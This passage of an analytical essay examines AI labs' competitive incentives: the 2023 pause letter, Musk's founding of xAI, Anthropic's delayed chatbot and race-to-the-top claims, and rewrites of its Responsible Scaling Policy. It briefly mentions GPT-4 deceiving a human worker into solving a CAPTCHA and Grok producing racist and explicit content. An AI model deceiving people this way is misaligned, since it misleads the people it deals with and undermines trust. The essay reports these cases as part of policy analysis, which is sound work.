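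If that was true, OpenAI was already doing most of what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons. It could easily have turned the plan into a promise, which would have helped competitors who otherwise had to guess. Morgan Stanley, for example, had concluded in February from Nvidia's sales figures that training for GPT-5 had begun. Altman disclosed the plan but did not commit to it or offer to let anyone inspect OpenAI's compliance. A lab that was only waiting for reassurance about its rivals would have had good reason to do both. But OpenAI may not have wanted to set a precedent for outsiders deciding when it could train.

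Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". At the end of May he signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for any specific action by OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) remarked that it was hardly more nuanced than the letter.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Bill Gates said that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem.

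Over the next six months, OpenAI introduced plugins and made GPT-4 generally available to developers. Google released PaLM 2 in May, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 followed in July. None of these models surpassed GPT-4, so the pause would probably have allowed all of them. It might have stopped Gemini, a more ambitious model that Google was developing that spring and announced in December. A limit on training above GPT-4's level would therefore have let much of the commercial race continue, at least for those six months.

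In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained that companies acknowledged a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen (*Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories*, 2023). Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom". He said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He had some success with this. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", but also that the debate had deepened public unease about AI.

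### What signing cost Musk

Musk gave up almost nothing by signing. xAI had a handful of staff and no model, so it was not going to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 by September. Its first Grok model, released in November, scored 73% on MMLU by xAI's own account, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The pause would have constrained the leading developers while leaving xAI free to hire, raise money, buy chips and train its first models. Musk ran some risk of looking hypocritical later, but this was a weak constraint and did not deter him.

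A pause could also have helped Musk. If a leader that is 18 months ahead pauses for six months, a newcomer that keeps working may end up only 12 months behind. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs dismissed a similar worry about other countries, arguing that six months was too short for them to catch up. That may be right, but a late entrant can benefit from narrowing the gap even if it doesn't catch up.

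Signing the letter was harmless to Musk but not a very promising way to catch up. OpenAI, the company he most wanted to beat, was not about to train GPT-5, so a pause would have done little to slow it. And if the letter's organiser did not expect the labs to stop, Musk can hardly have counted on it.

### The stated reason for xAI

In a public audio discussion on 14 July 2023, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and that he wanted "to build a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He said he thought a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). According to The Tribune, he presented xAI as an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, after accusing companies such as Google and OpenAI of developing AI without considering the risks to humans.

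Founding xAI can be consistent with signing the letter. The signatories asked everyone to stop together, and a person who wanted that but saw it would not happen could decide that a safer competitor was the next best thing. Askell and colleagues described a company that reasons this way.

The timing fits less well. Musk announced xAI ten weeks before the six months were up and had started building it before he signed, so it was not a fallback after the pause failed. People also disagree about what the danger is. Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI for xAI, said in the July discussion that the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities". Another competitor would reduce that danger but probably worsen an out-of-control race. The letter also said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a description that covers Musk as well as Altman.

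When Musk's lawyers in the OpenAI case wanted to talk about the dangers of AI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them that their client, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

### Two readings of Musk

On the charitable reading, Musk feared AI long before he had an AI company to promote. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and helped found OpenAI the same year, partly because Google alarmed him. On this reading, he wanted everyone to stop in 2023, thought they probably wouldn't, and prepared to compete. He also took on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI (Fortune, 2023). On the uncharitable reading, he had lost control of OpenAI, wanted the leading developers held back while he built a rival, and kept quiet about his interest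 because disclosing it would have weakened the call for a pause.

Both readings predict that Musk would sign the letter and found xAI. Telling them apart requires looking for occasions when caution would have gone against Musk's interests, or when he could have made his concern more credible and chose not to.

Musk did not mention xAI when he signed the pause letter in March 2023. He could have announced the company and promised that it would observe the pause too. That promise would have been easy to make, and it would have answered the obvious suspicion that he wanted rivals to stop while he caught up. His silence counts only moderately against him, because founders often keep new companies quiet for ordinary business reasons. I think his answer in court counts more. He defended the omission by pointing out that the letter bound nobody, which is close to calling it an empty gesture.

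Musk told the court that AI would be safe only if the people building it were "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. Savitt, who was arguing for the other side, implied that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in charge. Axios also noted that Grok had repeatedly posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. These failures are far less serious than human extinction, but a company that set out to be the careful alternative should have found them among the easier ones to prevent.

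Musk's recent dealings with rivals are even harder to reconcile with the charitable reading. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, *Not 'Used to Losing'*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reported that by November SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, was renting data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk has said that Google's attitude to AI first alarmed him. Someone who mainly feared what rivals would build would be reluctant to rent them computing capacity.

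Musk's early fear was probably sincere, since he spent money on it when he had no AI company that could benefit. There is little sign that the fear has since slowed xAI down. The best test would be whether Musk chose to wait if xAI were clearly ahead. He supported a slowdown again in September 2026, but his company was behind then too.

Signalling and sincere belief therefore fit Musk best of the five explanations, and both could be true. Commitment failure hardly applies, because he promised nothing on xAI's behalf and xAI did not train a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause. A collective action problem could explain why he joined a race he disliked, but not why he kept quiet about the company.

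### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful

Amodei did not sign the letter and still thinks he was right. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are worth slowing down to study. Amodei had a commercial interest in this view, since Anthropic was a few months from releasing Claude 2, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

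In 2023, the letter's supporters had mostly proposed institutional measures, such as new regulators, a register of large computing facilities, audits, and liability for harm. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," Aguirre said in a statement from the Future of Life Institute six months after the letter. The institute conceded that these measures would take longer than a six-month pause, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

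Both sides could be right. Suppose that models worth studying arrive in 2026 and dangerous ones in 2028, and that a pause in 2023 would have delayed both by six months. Alignment researchers would still have had two years to study models before dangerous ones arrived, so the pause would have helped them little. A legislature that began work in 2023 would have had five and a half years before dangerous models arrived, instead of five. Labs could have reduced even that gain by buying chips during the pause and training larger models as soon as it ended.

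Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also a little too strong. The institute's FAQs mention a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The deception was crude, but researchers could have learned something from it.

His own plan in 2026 depends on outside evaluators working inside the labs and on governments helping companies coordinate. The letter's supporters wanted to start building this kind of oversight three years earlier, and it would have been useful by 2026. But governments and labs could have started without a pause, and it is not obvious that six months without larger training runs would have made them more eager to do so.

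## Anthropic's attempt to lead without speeding up the field

Amodei thought an industry-wide pause made little sense in 2023, but in 2022 his company, Anthropic, had held back a chatbot it could have released before ChatGPT. The founders wanted to stay close enough to the frontier to study the most capable models and influence the companies building them, without making those companies hurry.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

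Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues. Some of them had worked out scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and had led the training of GPT-3. They expected far more powerful systems to follow. Amodei said in March 2025 that they had left because they didn't feel OpenAI's leaders were taking the consequences seriously (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

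Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, makes the research case for building large models. Some dangers may not arise until systems approach human ability, and some safety methods need a capable model to work. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer, and weak models argue too badly to show whether this helps. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to demonstrate it using large models. In that case, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to "sound the alarm".

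This argument supports having large models to study, but doesn't by itself require selling them. The reason to sell them is to pay for building them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that the founders had discussed living on donations and doing only research, but that he and Amodei thought becoming a non-profit was probably a bad idea. Amodei has said that a cutting-edge model could eventually cost $100 billion to train, which no charity could pay. A safety team inside another laboratory could have studied that laboratory's models without adding a competitor, but it would have depended on managers it might not trust, and Anthropic's founders had just lost confidence in theirs.

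Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 statement that research done for safety must not end up speeding "the deployment of dangerous technologies", but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it said it would be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It set no limit on how capable a model it would release. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the statement, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate.

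### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It wrote in the March 2023 statement that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it, and that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei later put more weight on competition. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". In February 2026, according to NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months". Some evidence suggests that he did not add the competitive motive afterwards to look good. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, has recalled that in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Amodei described a policy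 of not contributing to an arms race.

Whether Anthropic's approach benefited the world depends on what it is compared with. A Reuters investigation, carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), found that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

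| Scenario | When the first hugely popular chatbot might have appeared |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it can | About September 2022, six months before Claude's actual release |
| What happened | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic does not exist | About March 2023, if OpenAI had kept to that date |

Holding Claude back delayed the race by two or three months compared with releasing it at once. But the race still began more than three months earlier than it would have in a world without Anthropic, even though Anthropic had released nothing. Amodei himself uses a world without Anthropic as the baseline in his November 2026 essay, where he writes that the company's purpose was to reduce the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

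The dates are rough, and the Reuters account relies on anonymous sources. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was reportedly working on a separate chat interface, so OpenAI might have launched something before March anyway. If Anthropic hadn't existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster. Still, the episode shows a weakness in withholding a model, since Anthropic couldn't stop a competitor from hearing about Claude and assuming that a launch was close.

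Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is better evidence about motives. In a 2023 CSET brief on costly signals, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an instalment cost. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the passage angered Altman.) But Anthropic gave up its head start months before it told the public, which fits sincere belief better than signalling because it had little audience to impress. The sacrifice probably also looked smaller then than it does now, because hardly anyone foresaw how popular a chatbot would be.

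### What Anthropic had promised before Claude 3

As Branwen understood the policy, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its research but sell access only to second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to release a better model before catching up. Anthropic's first two releases seemed to follow this policy, since Claude 2 was still clearly weaker than GPT-4.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. Willison noted in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that the scores Anthropic reported for Opus, the largest version, consistently beat GPT-4's. No other model had done that in the year since GPT-4 came out. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it believed "being at the frontier of AI development" was the most effective way to steer the technology towards good outcomes. Some of the company's supporters believed it had promised not to do this.

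| Audience | What Anthropic's leaders told them, or seemed to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic | Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch | His later account of what Amodei told him |
| Gwern Branwen, October 2022 | Anthropic would release only second-best models | His recollection, which he published in 2024 |
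| Listeners to a Future of Life Institute podcast | Anthropic should not be "racing ahead", but should work with models "reasonably close to state of the art" | Amodei's recorded remarks |
| The public, March 2023 | Anthropic did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities | *Core views on AI safety* |
| Possible investors, 2023 | Whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | A leaked pitch deck |

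Anthropic has not promised in any public document to stay behind the frontier. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, said that before he joined he never had the impression that the company had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He said the early strategy was to think carefully about each release, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy had since replaced it with a rule to scale up only as fast as the company's safeguards allowed. Other employees have said that staying behind was a priority in the early years but never an explicit commitment.

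Claude 3 also may not have advanced the frontier much. Anthropic compared it with the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. In an independent test on 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Claude 3 Opus scored 27.3. So Anthropic may have technically kept the commitment Moskovitz remembered. But race dynamics depend on what competitors and customers believe, and Anthropic had told them it was ahead.

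Anthropic seems to have broken no public promise, but to have benefited from a private understanding that it did not correct. Moskovitz and Branwen gave similar accounts, which makes a mishearing less likely. A reputation for not racing helped Anthropic attract researchers and donors who would have avoided an ordinary competitor. Because only a few people knew of the understanding, Anthropic could drop it without announcing or explaining the change, which is a mild form of commitment failure.

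The pitch deck is more troubling, because the signalling explanation predicts that the message will change with the audience. The two messages do not strictly contradict each other, since a company could train a far better model than it sells. But few investors would put in billions if they knew the company planned to keep its product second-best. A more generous explanation is that Amodei changed his mind. ChatGPT came out between his conversation with Branwen and the pitch, and once a race had begun, Anthropic could no longer prevent it by waiting.

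*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best product, it could charge high prices, and the prospect of those profits would attract investment. With several comparable products, investors cannot tell who will win and expect more competition, so they have less reason to invest heavily in any one company. This effect is real, but the opposite effect is also plausible. A second company that matches the leader shows investors that the leader can be caught, which may persuade them to fund a third.

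### A week of testing in 2025

Anthropic faced its next well-documented choice between speed and caution in February 2025, when it was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model might help people make biological weapons.

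Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, where they set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours. Amodei replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

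Amodei called the delay "painful" although it lasted only days, which suggests the pressure was strong. He deserves some credit for refusing the faster option when a missed launch could have unsettled investors. But the tests came out well, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have held the model back for months if the results had been bad. "You can't really fight the market head-on," Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek. Matthew Yglesias, a writer whom Amodei has consulted on his essays, told the magazine that Anthropic was acting in good faith but that this might not change the situation: "If you're racing, it's hard to be safe".

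### How a race to the top would work

Amodei's answer is the race to the top, in which the market rewards safety. He writes in the November 2026 essay that a careful company can share its safety methods and publish detailed analyses of risk to help the public oversee the whole industry better. He explains most fully how such a company can influence competitors through the people it recruits.

Amodei asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell rival companies why. Once a few have told a rival, he says, that company becomes "much more interested" in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one coordinates it.

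Suppose a practice costs a rival $20 million a year, and lacking it would lose the rival ten researchers worth $5 million each. The rival saves $30 million by copying the practice. If the practice is instead to delay a leading model by six months at a cost of $2 billion, keeping the same ten researchers, worth $50 million, doesn't justify copying it. The race to the top should therefore spread practices that are cheap and visible to job candidates, but do little to spread delay, which people worried about lost time want most.

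Amodei insists that "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic's staff have not always used the phrase so carefully. When the company launched Claude 4 in May 2025, product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Fortune (2025) that "this is a race to the top", and that Anthropic wanted to improve AI for everybody by "putting pressure on all the labs" to do so safely. A competitor could easily take that as pressure to build a better model.

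The mechanism also depends on Anthropic's reputation among the people it wants to hire. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If safety-minded researchers stop seeing Anthropic as the careful choice, they will be less able to cite its caution when they turn down other companies.

### Which practices spread

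Amodei's evidence for the recruiting effect is mostly his own experience. The essay's example is a "practice X", which names neither the practice nor a company, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. A fairer test is to look at what other companies did after Anthropic acted first.

| Anthropic's practice | What competitors did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework in September 2023 | OpenAI published one about three months later and Google DeepMind about eight months later | Governments were asking for such policies |
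| Published research on how models work internally | Other labs did similar research | The research began before Anthropic existed |
| Kept research on capabilities private | OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4 | Secrecy protects a lead |
| Restricted access to a model with dangerous cyber abilities in April 2026 | OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 within about three months | The US government reportedly asked OpenAI to do so |
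| Held back a chatbot in 2022 to avoid a race | No competitor is known to have done the same | |

Anthropic's safety framework is Amodei's best example of leading without speeding up the field. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed "within a few months". Other companies did follow, but more slowly than he said. Anthropic gave competitors a document to imitate and probably made it awkward for them not to have one. Official pressure would likely have produced something similar eventually, so Anthropic's contribution was perhaps to get the frameworks adopted sooner and to shape their contents.

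Amodei said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had no commercial value for Anthropic's first four years, and that the company published all its work on it for others to use. Competitors benefit from this. However, Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whom Amodei credits with founding the field, had been doing such research before the company existed, so some of it would have spread without Anthropic.

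The 2026 case is the most informative because it involved a sacrifice that competitors would not want to make. On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare first. OpenAI also restricted a release that summer, but reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so this may not be the striking success for the recruiting theory that it would otherwise appear to be. Anthropic's example may have given officials the idea, but it would then have influenced OpenAI through the government, which is not the route Amodei describes.

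Competitors most readily copied the practices that required little sacrifice or, in the case of secrecy, were profitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called voluntary steps, and encouraging other companies to follow them, "a no-brainer", but wrote that government action would also be necessary to some extent. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that sometimes a competitor does "something great and we follow them".

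### The objection that Anthropic adds a competitor

Critics can accept that Anthropic tests carefully and means what it says, and still argue that it leaves other developers less time for testing. Every customer it wins and every benchmark it tops gives OpenAI and Google a reason to move sooner. By competing, Anthropic also helps shrink the lead of whichever company is ahead. A company that is a year ahead can spend three extra months on testing and keep its lead, but one that is two months ahead would lose it.

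The rush to launch ChatGPT is the strongest evidence for this view, and later episodes support it. According to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, said that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa".

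Amodei's first reply is that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. This argument has become more convincing over time. One more competitor made a large difference when only a few labs could see how good chatbots had become, but it makes less difference now that several companies and a number of Chinese developers are in the race. The argument is weakest for 2022, when Anthropic's existence seems to have mattered most.

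He also writes that at many points the company has sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The examples vary a good deal in what the company gave up and in whether they slowed anything.

- **The first Claude.** Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and had probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. This is the largest claimed sacrifice, though a small company might have struggled to serve ChatGPT's audience even if it had launched first.
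- **Mythos.** Amodei has said that Anthropic held the model back for four months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. The company launched Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards, nine weeks after the April announcement, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date.
- **Chinese customers.** Constantin also reports that Anthropic turned away firms under Chinese control. It lost sales by doing so, but the decision did nothing to slow its American competitors.
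- **Chip policy.** On the same podcast, according to NDTV, Amodei said that the company's positions had made some of its own chip suppliers "very angry".

These choices are good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than revenue, but weaker evidence that its strategy works, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up the field. The sacrifices may also be smaller than they used to be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model in November 2026. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have taken the delay as a hint that the model was unusually powerful. But a delay that shareholders welcome is a weak test of whether Anthropic would put safety ahead of their interests. Before the flotation, the founders told investors that they would make one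 earlier decision again, which Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, presents as the decision to hold Claude back.

Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension" between pushing other developers to do better by leading and accelerating the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This makes Anthropic's old policy, as Branwen understood it, look like a serious alternative. A company just behind the leader could still study near-frontier models, publish its methods and compete for recruits, while giving others less reason to hurry. It would earn less, and might fall too far behind to matter if customers used only the best model. The case for taking the lead depends on whether the extra influence and money are worth the extra acceleration, and Amodei does not estimate either the benefits or the acceleration.

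## Safety pledges rewritten to depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, spread further than any of its other practices. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI. That February, Anthropic withdrew the part of its policy that could have set it back most, a promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready. It gave other developers' behaviour as the main reason.

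### The if-then rule

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 to deal with dangers that did not exist yet. It tied its precautions to what a model could do, rather than to a guess about when the dangers would arrive. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

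Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

The rule had an effect at least once. That same month, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic was not sure the model had passed the threshold but applied the safeguards as a precaution, and later said the cost had been reasonable.

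Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had therefore been conditional in principle. Many people nevertheless took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

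### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". Its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all of them. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

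Anthropic therefore divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains what it expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| If AI can | Anthropic plans to | Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
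| Help skilled teams make novel ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against state-backed thieves |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, research better security, and test its models' alignment | Make a strong argument that no user, state, employee or AI system could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

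Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons on its own. It promises less on the other standards, and said of its industry recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that with AI advancing so quickly, the company had not felt that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

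Anthropic added two requirements to its policy. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

### What Anthropic promises in Appendix A

Appendix A contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

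Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, gives two ways to cross this threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If extra computing power and better algorithms normally improved models by a factor of 9 each year, Anthropic would have to see or expect an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year.

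| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs, as far as it can tell |
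| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for similar effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor with a highly capable model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors have | Use its best judgement |

The last two rows cover the situations that the three promises leave out, which are probably most of the situations Anthropic will face. American labs are usually only months apart, so clear evidence of a long lead will be uncommon. Strong evidence that every competitor is careful will also be hard to get, since labs keep their security arrangements and unreleased models private. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has to match all the others, although it must still try to copy improvements that take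 few resources.

Even Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads lasts only while that lead is significant. If it were four months ahead and needed six months to finish its safeguards, it would delay until the lead stopped being significant, perhaps after three months. Appendix A would then allow it to go ahead before the safeguards were finished. The promise is still serious, and it fits the collective action explanation.

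The demand for strong evidence makes cooperation harder. In the earlier assurance game, holding back was in a lab's interest whenever it was more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back too. If "strong evidence" means 90% confidence, Anthropic has not promised to hold back when its confidence is between 50% and 90%, even though that would be in its interest. Two labs that both adopted Appendix A could also keep racing if neither had strong safeguards, because each lab's promise to delay applies only once the other is already careful. Some lab has to go first, and the plans that Anthropic intends to carry out regardless of what others do are valuable mainly for that reason.

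In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Appendix A also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the promises may soon apply even if they do not yet.

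### The three stated reasons

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring it.

**It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but few people are persuaded when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed.

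**Governments had not stepped in.** Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but a company can comply with such rules while its rivals keep much weaker safeguards.

**A company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher standards.** Anthropic cited the RAND research institute's highest security level, SL5, which is meant to protect even the top-priority targets of the world's most capable hackers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

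The last reason is the most persuasive, since a promise not to proceed without an impossible safeguard is a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated their purpose. The argument that the thresholds are blurred is weaker, because Anthropic had already dealt with that problem in May 2025 by applying the safeguards without being sure it needed them. Doing so is a greater burden at higher levels, but then that burden is the reason for the change, and the ambiguity adds little to the case.

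Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in a separate post, which Williams and Freund summarize. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so its staff had a reason not to admit it. A company that judges its own models will find it easier to be honest if admitting a problem has milder consequences. But this argument would justify weakening almost any rule that a company enforces on itself. The usual remedy is to have someone else make the judgement, which Anthropic did only in part, by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports.

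### Amendments since February

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it, and that doubling refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2, 29 April | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
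| 3.3, 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefined the AI research threshold again, limited who must see complete Risk Reports, and required Anthropic to disclose that it had removed material from the public version |

The changes both tightened and loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave outsiders more power. Version 3.3 extended the weapons threshold to cover weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, where version 3.0 referred to damage far beyond that. But it also raised the capability a model needs to meet the threshold, from giving a capable team significant help to replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

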